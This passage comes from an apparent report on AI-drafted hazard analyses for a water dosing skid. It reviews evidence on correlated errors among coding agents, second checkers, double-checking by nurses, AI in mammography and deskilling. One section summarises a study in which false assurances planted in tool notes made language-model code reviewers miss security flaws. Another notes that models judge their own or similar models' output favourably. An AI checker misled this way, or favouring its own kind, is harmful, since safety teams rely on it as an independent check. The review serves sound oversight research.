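Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the answers with those of a carefully tested reference program.

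The programs were very good individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, and on some inputs eight were wrong at once. On a questionnaire about which parts had been hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers. An unclear specification can't have been the whole cause, because Knight and Leveson had already revised it after problems in an earlier experiment.

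Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the result, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. At NASA, Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming that versions fail independently at the extremely low failure rates life-critical software needs.

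In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They gave the original specification to five agent systems, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini, which ran 23 models in total. Each model wrote the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests and went on to the million tests.

Two or more programs failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. (This ratio of 3.7 is not ρ, because it compares makers with each other.) Most of the faulty programs had trouble with the same two conditions, which involve whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many calculated the circle through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. When the points are almost in a line, the first circle can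 be much larger than the second. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent systems.

Having several versions still helped. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three and took a majority vote in each. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group 419 times.

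Majority voting removed mistakes made by only one program, but not those shared by most of the group. If three programs each failed independently on 419 inputs in a million, the majority would be wrong about once in two million runs, but the worst groups were wrong 419 times in a million.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit across many more tasks in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Twelve models, mostly small or older ones, wrote programs for 224 contest problems. Taking the majority answer of five programs raised the share of completely correct results from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently; the figure for groups of three was 43%.

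On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, 72% of program pairs shared significantly more failures than chance would explain, compared with 66% on ordinary tests. The worked example has the same pattern, with the hard hazards accounting for most of the escapes. Many hazards in safety analysis are also edge cases, such as an idle pump next to an empty main.

### Five candidates for the second check

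The table lists several options for the second check of an AI-written analysis, with a rough judgement of how each would do on three errors in the skid's analysis. Nobody has published a value of ρ for any of these pairings in hazard analysis.

| Second checker | The siphon is missing | The fault tree treats the trip as independent of the controller | The tree's arithmetic is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
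| Engineer who has not seen the draft | Fair chance, better if she knows how crews do maintenance | Good chance if she traces the wiring | May catch it, but slowly |
| Engineer who has read the draft | Poor chance | Fair chance if she opens the wiring drawing | May catch it, but slowly |
| Same model in a new session | Poor chance | Fair chance if someone supplies the drawing and asks directly | Good chance if it runs a calculation |
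| Another company's model | Somewhat better chance | Fair chance if someone supplies the drawing and asks directly | Good chance if it runs a calculation |
| Deterministic tool | None, unless someone has written a rule for siphons | Certain, but only with complete wiring data and a rule for shared parts | Certain |

#### A person

Ghanem expects people and language models to fail in different places, because they learn from different material in different ways. Part of the evidence comes from image recognition, which is a very different task from a HAZOP. Small changes to an image that reliably fool image-recognition software affect people much less, and only when they have very little time to look.

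The programming experiments are a reason for caution, because they suggest that people and models find some of the same things hard. According to Ron and colleagues, a follow-up study of the students' programs traced most of their shared failures to a few kinds of fault, especially in geometric calculations. Forty years later, the coding agents also had trouble with geometry. However, neither experiment had a person check an AI's work.

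A person's advantage over the AI may come more from knowing the plant than from reasoning better. Someone who has drained that water main herself has a reason to think of the siphon, even if she reasons no better than the AI. A team could therefore choose someone from maintenance or operations over a second analyst with the same training as the first, at least for hazards that depend on how people use the equipment.

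Much of this advantage may disappear once the reviewer has read the draft. Ghanem predicts, as a hypothesis to test, that a reviewer's ρ is higher if she sees the AI's answer before recording her own. She can still usefully check individual claims against the drawings.

#### The same model again

Running the same model a second time takes little effort but gives the least independent check. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, 34 of the 52 pairs of faulty programs from the same agent system (65%) failed on exactly the same inputs. Nogueira and colleagues found that groups of five programs from one model achieved only 24% of the gain available from independence.

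Nogueira and colleagues tried a plain request, a request to reason step by step and a request for an unconventional solution. Programs from different prompts failed together almost as much as programs from the same prompt. So telling the model to "think like a sceptical safety engineer" may change the tone of its review more than the hazards it finds. Ghanem cites evidence that models recognise their own writing and score it more favourably than people do.

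#### Another company's model

A model from another company should repeat fewer of the first model's mistakes, but a different product name is weak evidence that it will. Among 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agent systems, 87 (55%) failed on exactly the same inputs. Ghanem attributes this to companies training on much of the same public text, sometimes starting from a common base model, and testing their models in similar ways. A safety team can increase the overlap by giving both models the same prompt and the same out-of-date drawing.

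Some combinations are much better than others. None of the 11 Codex programs that passed the first tests failed in the main experiment, so any of them would have exposed the circle mistake. In the study by Nogueira and colleagues, the two models whose failures overlapped least scored 0.80 on a scale where 0 means independence, and the pair of weaker models with the most overlap scored 2.40. A team that can test several models should use the results to choose which to pair.

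A second checker's accuracy matters as well as its independence, because a weak model can make different mistakes from the first and still be a poor checker. Groups of five from a single model achieved less of their possible gain than mixed groups but were completely correct more often (94% against 91%), probably because the strongest models supplied more of the single-model groups.

Better models may also make more similar mistakes. Tan cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models, in which the larger and more accurate ones had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Goel and colleagues, in another 2025 paper that both Tan and Ghanem cite, found that models' mistakes grow more similar as the models improve, and that a model acting as a judge favours models like itself. If this trend still holds, a team that upgrades both its maker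 and its checker could see fewer errors but a higher ρ. It would then overestimate the protection if it kept using the old value.

#### An AI checker that reads other people's findings

Most AI checkers get the first analysis or another tool's output along with the raw drawings, and may rely on it too heavily. Liu and Gao (2026) tested this in *Trusting the Tool*. They asked language models to decide whether pieces of C and C++ code had a security flaw, and supplied notes from an analysis program about which safety checks the code contained. Some notes were false assurances that a check existed, such as a value check on line 12, and others were false alarms that a check was missing.

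False assurances made some models miss more flaws. One DeepSeek model found 75% of the flawed pieces of code when given true notes, but 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. Of seven models that Liu and Gao tested later, four lost between 13 and 19 points. Two of the first four configurations were not misled.

False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy. On code that had already been fixed, the same DeepSeek model was right 79% of the time with false alarms and 67% with true notes. Apparently, the alarm prompted the model to look for the supposedly missing check and find it, whereas an assurance gave it no reason to look.

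The "existing protection" column of a HAZOP contains only assurances, such as "Analyser trips the pump". An AI checker that reads the whole table may accept them without consulting the wiring drawing, as a tired engineer might. In tests on code, Liu and Gao found that prompt instructions didn't reliably help. Checking each note against the code in a separate request, then showing the model which notes had failed, recovered 12 points for one model on 300 new pairs of functions. A second model gained about half as much, and that gain was not statistically significant.

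A safety team could copy this by having the AI check one protection at a time against the drawings before it reviews the table. Even the same model might be useful for this, because it would be testing a stated claim. The check would not find hazards missing from the table.

#### A deterministic tool

A deterministic tool doesn't rely on expectations about what a normal dosing skid looks like, so it doesn't share the AI's blind spots. Ghanem describes its weakness as coverage, because it finds every fault of the kinds someone wrote it to find, but no others. A proof that software meets its specification has a similar limit, since it rests on assumptions about the hardware and the program that translates the code.

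The skid has no automatic check for shared components, but an engineer could write one if the company stored its wiring as structured data. The check would list every part that two branches of a fault tree share, and it would flag the controller every time. If the data left out the power supply, the check would always miss the fuse that both branches depend on.

Such tools are a good way to preserve lessons. After a siphon incident, a company could write a rule that flags every tank standing above the pipe it feeds. The rule would work on every later project, including rushed ones, but someone has to recognize the siphon hazard before anyone can write the rule.

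### Agreement without a reference answer

Knight and Leveson had their reference program, and Ron and colleagues wrote their own and tested it with 82 separate checks. Both groups could therefore count the inputs on which several programs were wrong. A new plant has no such reference, so if the engineer and the AI both miss the siphon, their analyses will agree and comparing them won't reveal the omission.

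Software engineers had already made the mistake of treating agreement as proof. Knight and Leveson describe two earlier experiments in which researchers counted two programs as correct whenever their outputs matched, so errors that both programs shared could pass as right answers. Some engineers recommended this method for testing safety-critical software because it spared them from having to work out the correct output.

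Disagreement between two checkers is more informative than agreement. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway control system that ran two programs and switched the signals to red if their results differed. The system could stop a train without knowing which program was wrong. A safety team can likewise keep a hazard open when only one of its two lists contains it.

The best available evidence about what both lists omit is indirect. If ρ was high when the team tested the same pair of checkers on an older plant, the team should expect more shared omissions in the new analysis than it would estimate from the separate miss rates. It could then use its remaining hours on the hard parts, such as start-up and maintenance, or bring in a third person who knows the site.

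## Whether a second person finds more errors

A second checker with different blind spots helps only if she actually checks the work. Two people can review a page together and notice no more than one of them would have alone, and each can leave the careful work to the other. Researchers have measured how many errors pairs of nurses, radiologists and students catch, but nobody in these studies was searching for hazards in an engineering design.

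### Two nurses and one dose

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a high-risk medicine, such as insulin or chemotherapy, before a patient receives it. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose from the prescription without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for example by holding up the syringe and asking, "Five units, right?"

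Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then looked for errors by comparing the observers' notes with the patients' records. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses:

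| What the nurses did | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent double-check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed double-check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete double-check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

The nurses nearly always followed the policy, but only one dose in a hundred received an independent check. Double-checking was associated with 11% lower odds of an error, with a 95% interval from 35% lower to 21% higher. This is consistent with a modest benefit but isn't reliable evidence of one. The 36 independent checks were too few to show whether independence helps.

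For the other 1,577 doses, nurses could choose whether to double-check, and they did so for 416. The double-checked doses had 29% lower odds of an error (interval 5% to 46% lower), and their errors were potentially less serious. Perhaps nurses asked for a check when something looked odd, which would give the second nurse a reason to look hard. Nurses who ask for checks may also be more careful in general. The study can't fully separate these explanations because nobody assigned the checks at random.

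The randomised trials that should settle whether double-checking finds more errors are weak. In a 2020 systematic review, Koyama and colleagues found 13 studies, including three randomised trials, and rated only three of the 13 as good.

The largest trial, published by Kruse and colleagues in 1992, covered three Australian wards for older patients. Over 46 weeks and 129,234 doses, the wards recorded 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses with one nurse checking and 2.12 with two. At the children's hospital's average of 6.4 minutes per double-check, preventing one recorded error on the Australian wards would take about 124 hours of checking. The true figure is probably lower, because the trial relied partly on voluntary incident reports, which miss many errors. According to *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, Kruse and colleagues doubted that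 such a small difference mattered clinically.

A 2016 trial by Modic and colleagues covered 5,238 insulin injections, but it measured errors differently in its two groups. Nurses who double-checked reported their own errors anonymously, while researchers searched the records of nurses following the usual policy. This difference probably made double-checking look better than it was. Double-checking still had no statistically significant effect once the analysis allowed for repeated injections by the same nurse.

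Douglass and colleagues (2018) came closest to a seeded-error test. They randomised 43 pairs of nurses to treat a simulated patient with either insulin, which needed a double-check under hospital policy, or the sedative midazolam, which did not. Each pair faced a wrong dose and a wrong drug. With a double-check, 33% of pairs caught the wrong dose, compared with 9% without one. All of the pairs with a double-check caught the wrong drug, compared with 54% of those without one.

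The differences are large, but the numbers are small and the intervals very wide. The nurses may also have taken more care with insulin regardless of the policy. Nurses found both errors more often in independent checks than in primed ones, which is the most useful result for a safety team. Even with a double-check, two-thirds of the pairs missed the wrong dose.

Of the good studies, an observational study in a Finnish hospital by Härkänen and colleagues (2015) is the most favourable to double-checking. Across 1,058 doses, double-checks were associated with 56% lower odds of an error. Härkänen and colleagues described the checks as independent, which fits the idea that independence matters, but Koyama and colleagues point out that the study did not compare independent checks with primed ones.

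Koyama and colleagues conclude that the evidence is insufficient to say whether, when or how hospitals should double-check. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a patient-safety organisation, replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers* that hospitals should still use independent checks judiciously. Both positions are compatible with giving a few high-consequence nodes a full second analysis and leaving the rest to ordinary review.

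### The step that people leave out

A double-check can fail because the pair skips the part that takes thought. Koyama and colleagues describe a study by Alsulami and colleagues (2014), who watched nurses give 2,000 doses in a British children's hospital. The nurses double-checked 11 of 15 steps at least 90% of the time, but they double-checked the dose calculation only 30% of the time. The second nurse has to redo the arithmetic to check a calculation but can confirm a name on a wristband at a glance.

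The equivalent in a hazard analysis would be a second engineer who confirms that every cell in the dosing skid's HAZOP is filled in but does not trace the trip signal through the wiring drawing. Her signature would not show whether she had traced it. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of why nurses skip checks, warns that a record of a completed check doesn't prove that the check was independent or that anyone was thinking. The barriers it lists include interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the check is unnecessary.

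Simulations have shown that staff may skip most of a double-check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff prepared and gave an opioid in a room with planted mistakes. They completed a median of one of the seven items in the double-check. They checked the dosage most often, with 48% doing so.

People can also discuss an error without recognising it. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that staff made while ordering or preparing a drug and could still have caught at the double-check. All 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses discussed the step that was wrong. Resuscitation is far more hurried than a HAZOP, and these 29 cases don't show how often double-checks fail. But two engineers with plenty of time could still read "Analyser trips the pump" aloud and accept it without noticing the error.

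Cochran and colleagues studied 12 rural US hospitals and found that a smaller share of errors reached the patient when staff scanned bar codes (four of 12) than when one person checked (16 of 23) or a second person double-checked (nine of ten). The counts are too small for a firm comparison, but they fit the pattern that a deterministic tool is the better choice for any check that a rule can fully describe.

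### When each person relies on the other

Social loafing is the tendency to try less hard in a group than alone. In her report to NASA, Skitka summarises experiments by Harkins and Szymanski (1989) in which people worked alone or in groups of three. People in groups thought of 75% as many uses for a common object as people working alone, and made more than twice as many errors when watching a screen for brief flashes. A hazard review similarly requires people to think of possibilities and notice rare events.

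Reduced effort doesn't necessarily make a second person useless. Suppose a lone checker misses 20% of errors, and that two checkers miss errors independently of each other:

| Checkers | Each one misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 20% | 20% |
| Two people at full effort | 20% | 4% |
| Two people who each miss twice as many | 40% | 16% |
| Two people who each miss 45% | 45% | 20% |

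If m is the lone checker's miss rate and each member of a pair misses k times as many errors, the pair together misses a share (k × m)² of the errors. The pair misses fewer errors than one person as long as k is below 1 ÷ √m, which is about 2.2 when m is 20%. At that rate, if each member misses twice as many errors as a lone checker, the second person still helps, but most of the benefit is lost.

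When errors are harder to find, less loafing is enough to cancel the benefit of a second checker. If a lone checker misses a certain kind of hazard half the time, a pair does worse than one person once loafing multiplies each member's miss rate by a factor k of more than about 1.4. If k were 2, both people would always miss the hazard. The calculation also favors pairs, because it assumes that their misses are independent.

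The presence of other people can also improve performance. Skitka cites a 1920 study by Allport in which 93% of participants thought of more word associations with others present than alone. Robert Zajonc's 1965 theory reconciles the two findings by proposing that the presence of others strengthens whatever a person is already inclined to do. Company should therefore help people who usually check, and may hurt people who usually trust the display.

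Skitka and her colleagues' training experiment with 144 students, described earlier, also compared 48 students flying the simulated cockpit alone with 48 crews of two. In each crew, the pilot steered and pressed the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the gauges and map while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. The experimenters told both students that they were responsible for monitoring.

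Adding a second student made no significant difference. Across all participants, the averages were 1.85 of six events missed and 3.25 of six wrong instructions followed. In the published version, *Automation bias and errors*, Skitka and colleagues (2000) describe crews and individuals as equally likely to make both kinds of error.

That wording is slightly too strong for the data. Given the spread of the scores, a crew would have had to miss about 0.7 fewer events than a lone student for the difference to be statistically significant. If a co-pilot had prevented a quarter of the omissions, the experiment would probably not have detected it. But the experiment is evidence against the idea that two people in front of one screen behave like two independent checkers. If each student had independently missed 31% of events, the overall average, a crew would have missed only about 10%, and the experiment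 could have detected a difference that large.

The crews also lacked most of what makes a second review independent. Both students saw the same display and the same prompts at the same moment, only one of them could act, and the co-pilot also had sums to do. The result applies best to two engineers going through the AI's draft together on a shared screen, and is much weaker evidence about an engineer who works alone from the drawings.

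### Who answers for the result

Making people accountable might stop them from relying on each other or on the AI. To support named responsibility, Stein writes that internalised accountability reduced both kinds of error, whereas merely following a procedure did not protect people in the same way. He cites *Accountability and Automation Bias* for both this and the crew result, but the crew experiment is in *Automation bias and errors*, and the finding about internalised accountability appears in a study of pilots.

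Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly simulated flights that gave them chances to make omission and commission errors. The researchers varied how accountable they made the pilots for their performance, but this had no significant effect. They noticed afterwards that pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors.

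Stein's claim goes further than the study supports. The researchers did not create the feeling of accountability, and a careful pilot may be more likely to report it. The study does not show how to produce that feeling in someone who lacks it, and the pressure the researchers did apply failed.

An experiment with 52 students had a better result. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, students identified enemies in a simulated combat task using an automated aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared when the experimenters made students accountable. Students in a short visual search may react differently from professional pilots, who already know that they answer for their flying. A chartered engineer who regularly signs safety documents is probably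 more like the pilots, so requiring another signature may have little effect.

Mosier and colleagues also noticed that when pilots explained their decisions, they tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. An engineer who fills in a form at the end of a review could make the same kind of honest mistake. It would be safer for her to note each drawing number and finding as she goes.

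### When AI takes the place of the second reader

Breast screening has had much larger trials than nursing or aviation, and some of them replaced a person with an AI. In standard double reading, two radiologists read each mammogram, so one can catch a cancer the other misses. Many cancers are still missed, and *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites detection rates of about 70% to 72% in the German programme between 2011 and 2016, despite double reading.

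The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether an AI could identify which mammograms need a second radiologist. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one read the rest. The program also helped the radiologists look for cancers in the images. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations went to a single reader.

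Early results showed that the AI group found more cancers with 44% less reading work. That alone could not show that the arrangement was safe, because some cancers found at screening would never have caused harm, and the radiologists might still have missed dangerous ones. The better test is the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published those results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The detection rates in the table come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review.

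| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to show that AI support would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The measured rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial narrowly met that target. It did not establish that AI support prevents interval cancers. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the result is compatible with anything from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more interval cancers per 1,000 women.

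This is strong evidence that one radiologist with a good AI can replace two radiologists on most mammograms. A person still read every image, and two people read the riskiest tenth. The trial did not test a single radiologist working without AI, so it is not evidence that one alone is enough.

The trial also can't separate the effect of sorting the images from the effect of showing radiologists what the AI had found. A Korean study suggests that seeing a good AI's output before deciding can help on balance. In a programme where one radiologist reads each mammogram, AI support was associated with a rise in detection from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000.

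The ScreenTrustCAD trial, by contrast, was close to a blind first assessment in a hospital, because the radiologists did not see the AI's results. If the AI's score was high enough, the examination went to a group discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. One radiologist plus the AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists, and possibly slightly more (a ratio of 1.04, interval 1.00 to 1.09). Two radiologists plus the AI found more than two radiologists alone.

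An AI's score can be wrong, which matters if a safety team uses it to choose which HAZOP nodes need a second engineer. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that, in a separate group of women, the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave its top score to 87% of the cancers found by screening and 45% of the interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, a single radiologist would have read the remaining cases.

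Screening programmes can accept that risk because they can measure it. They read hundreds of thousands of similar images, and most of the missed cancers become known within about two years. Even so, ruling out a 20% increase took a trial of more than 100,000 women. A water company might do five HAZOPs a year, all different, and a missed siphon could stay hidden for decades. The company couldn't know whether the nodes with low scores were safe to leave to one person. So MASAI supports using second reviews where the risk is highest, but it doesn't support letting the AI that wrote the HAZOP decide where that is.

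### Conditions for a useful second check

Four conditions seem to decide whether a second person is worth the time. The evidence for them is uneven:

| Condition | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The two people work separately | Nurses caught more planted errors in independent checks than in primed ones | Tested, but only in a small simulation that did not assign the kind of check at random |
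| The second person does not know the first result | Trials of judging before seeing AI advice | Tested, with mixed results overall and better ones when the advice is wrong |
| A named person answers for a stated judgement | Accountability helped students, but not pilots | Tested, with conflicting results |
| Neither person assumes that the other will catch the error | People try less hard in groups | Inferred from simple group tasks |

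Separate work may not be enough if the second engineer knows whose analysis she is checking. Koyama and colleagues suggest that a nurse may trust an experienced colleague too readily. In the simulation by Douglass and colleagues, some junior nurses let a senior nurse's error pass. The lead analyst could remove the names before anyone compares the analyses. In a small company everybody may still guess who wrote what, so it also helps if the second engineer is at least as senior as the first.

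A stated judgement is more specific than a signature under the word "reviewed". The engineer might write, "I traced the trip signal on the current wiring drawing, and it passes through the controller." Another engineer can check that sentence, and nobody can honestly write it without opening the drawing. It is a reasonable guess that stated judgements would make accountability work, but the experiments on pilots and students did not test this.

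Stopping people from counting on each other is harder. The second engineer knows that an AI and at least one colleague are also analysing the skid. The team could tell her to produce a record good enough to use on its own. Dividing the skid between two engineers would remove the temptation to rely on each other, but each part would have only one checker.

These conditions probably help more with wrong entries than with missing ones. A nurse checking a dose can compare it with the prescription, and an engineer checking the fault tree can compare it with the wiring drawing, but neither has such a document for a missing hazard like the siphon. In the crew experiment, the aid failed to announce some events. Although these were visible on a gauge or a map, the second student made no detectable difference. For missing hazards, the case for a second person depends on her repeating the whole analysis,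 a much larger task than any of these pairs had.

A written rule won't be enough to make the second person work separately. The children's hospital required double-checks, and its nurses did them, but almost always in a form that brought no measurable benefit. The same could easily happen with a safety procedure that calls for "independent review". A safety manager can compare timestamps to see whether the second engineer saved her record before first opening the AI's draft.

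## Whether analysts lose skill when AI does the work

A second engineer who works separately from the AI can catch its errors only if she can still analyse a system without it. Suppose her unaided list of hazards for the dosing skid has six entries and leaves out the siphon. She may have lost skill after years of working with AI, which is called deskilling. She may never have learned to analyse a system unaided, because she joined the company after it bought the AI. Or she may know how but have stopped early because working without the AI now feels slow.

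The list looks the same in all three cases, so a manager would need other information to tell them apart:

| Reason for the short list | Her unaided work before the AI arrived | Her list if she gets more time and a strong reason to try |
|---|---|---|
| She has lost the skill | Better | Still short |
| She never acquired it | None, or just as short | Still short |
| She is trying less hard | Better | Longer |

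Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, similarly distinguishes skills people already have from skills they are still forming. Fan applies this distinction to each task separately, so an engineer with twenty years of HAZOP experience is still a beginner when she does her first STPA. Most controlled experiments on AI and learning have tested students and other beginners. There is less evidence about experts doing their ordinary work, and much of it comes from colonoscopy.

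### Four Polish clinics

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist moves a camera through the large intestine to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The standard measure of how well endoscopists search is the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which they find at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that began using AI at the end of 2021. The AI marked suspected growths on the screen. It was on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their experience averaged 27.6 years.

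In the three months before the AI arrived, these doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 unaided procedures (22.4%). The drop was 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 10.5. After allowing for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

That is a large fall, but a comparison of two periods can't show that the AI caused it. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures that qualified for the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex don't capture. For more than a third of the unaided procedures, the researchers didn't know why the patient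 had been referred. They also had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI during the same months.

The procedures done with AI give another reason for doubt. In those, the doctors found adenomas 25.3% of the time (186 of 734), less often than they had unaided a few months earlier, though the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. A change in the patients would lower the detection rate both with and without AI, whereas a loss of unaided skill should matter less when the AI is there to help. But the doctors may also have begun to search less carefully even with the AI on.

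Chance may have contributed too, because groups that start with unusually high rates tend to drop back towards the average anyway. The detection rate of the five female endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while that of the 14 men fell only from 25.2% to 22.4%. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this tendency could explain the larger falls at the two centres with the highest starting rates.

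Even if the AI was the cause, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to decide without it, all of which amount to making less effort. The study lacked data on how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped to test this. Budzyń and colleagues also point out that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months. They use this to argue against other changes over time, but it also makes it less likely that the doctors forgot how to find adenomas.

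Other specialists responded cautiously. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, proposed that when a tool takes over part of the job, doctors may watch each image less closely but take more care to expose the whole lining of the bowel. Budzyń and two colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that trials should now test whether the effect is real.

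### Norway and Japan

The Norwegian trial did not find the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Seven were inexperienced, with between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies behind them, and six had done more than 1,000. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

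| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, but neither group's unaided rate changed significantly between the first and last phases. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower at the end, with an interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. The low end is a fall of about five percentage points in the rate, so the trial can't rule out a loss almost as large as the Polish one. Three of the six experienced doctors got worse and three got better.

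The Polish study also measured doctors' unaided work while they were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian study measured it after the AI was gone. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may fade once people stop using the tool. A doctor who recovered over her first few dozen unaided procedures might show little change across the whole final phase. If the effect wears off that easily, it would look more like a lapse in attention than the loss of a skill built over decades.

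Several features of the Norwegian trial could have hidden a loss of skill. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, and on average their final phase came 17 months after their first, so ordinary improvement could have offset any decline. Three of them did 25 or fewer procedures in that phase. The measure also excluded small polyps and relied on the doctors' own estimates of size. The experienced doctors did no better with the AI than without it, which may mean they paid it little attention and so had little opportunity to become dependent on it.

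The Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), covered three years at one hospital that had installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. It compared 2,356 patients examined with AI with 2,356 similar patients examined without it. Unaided detection did not decline. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the AI arrived continued to do well without it, and those who had found them in fewer patients showed no significant change. Pedersen and colleagues object that doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could mask some loss.

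The three studies don't establish that experienced doctors lose skill by using AI. Only the Polish one found a decline, and its cause is uncertain. Sánchez, whose review includes the Polish study, concludes that the evidence of harm from reliance on AI doesn't show how large or lasting the effects are.

The results may also understate the risk of skill loss in safety analysis. An endoscopist using AI still steers the camera and looks at the whole bowel, but an engineer who starts from a finished HAZOP doesn't need to search for hazards herself, so she gets much less practice at finding hazards such as a siphon.

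### When the help suddenly disappears

People can do worse without AI after only ten minutes of using it, too short a time to forget an established skill. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. The first two used fraction arithmetic and the third used reading comprehension. Half or slightly more of the participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with the answers in the fraction experiments. The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone. Participants could skip a problem without penalty.

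| Experiment | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved version | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerated the effect. The researchers had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, but someone who was poor at fractions could pass that test by copying the AI's answers. The second experiment screened people with an unaided test at the start instead, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6. The smaller gap was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping was not.

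Skipping explains only about half of the gap in each experiment, even if people would have solved every extra problem they skipped. The rest came from wrong answers, perhaps because people took less care or because those without AI had just had more practice.

The way people used the AI also seemed to matter. In the second experiment, those who mainly asked it for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints. The two groups had scored about the same on the opening test, but participants chose how to use the AI, so other differences between the groups could explain the gap.

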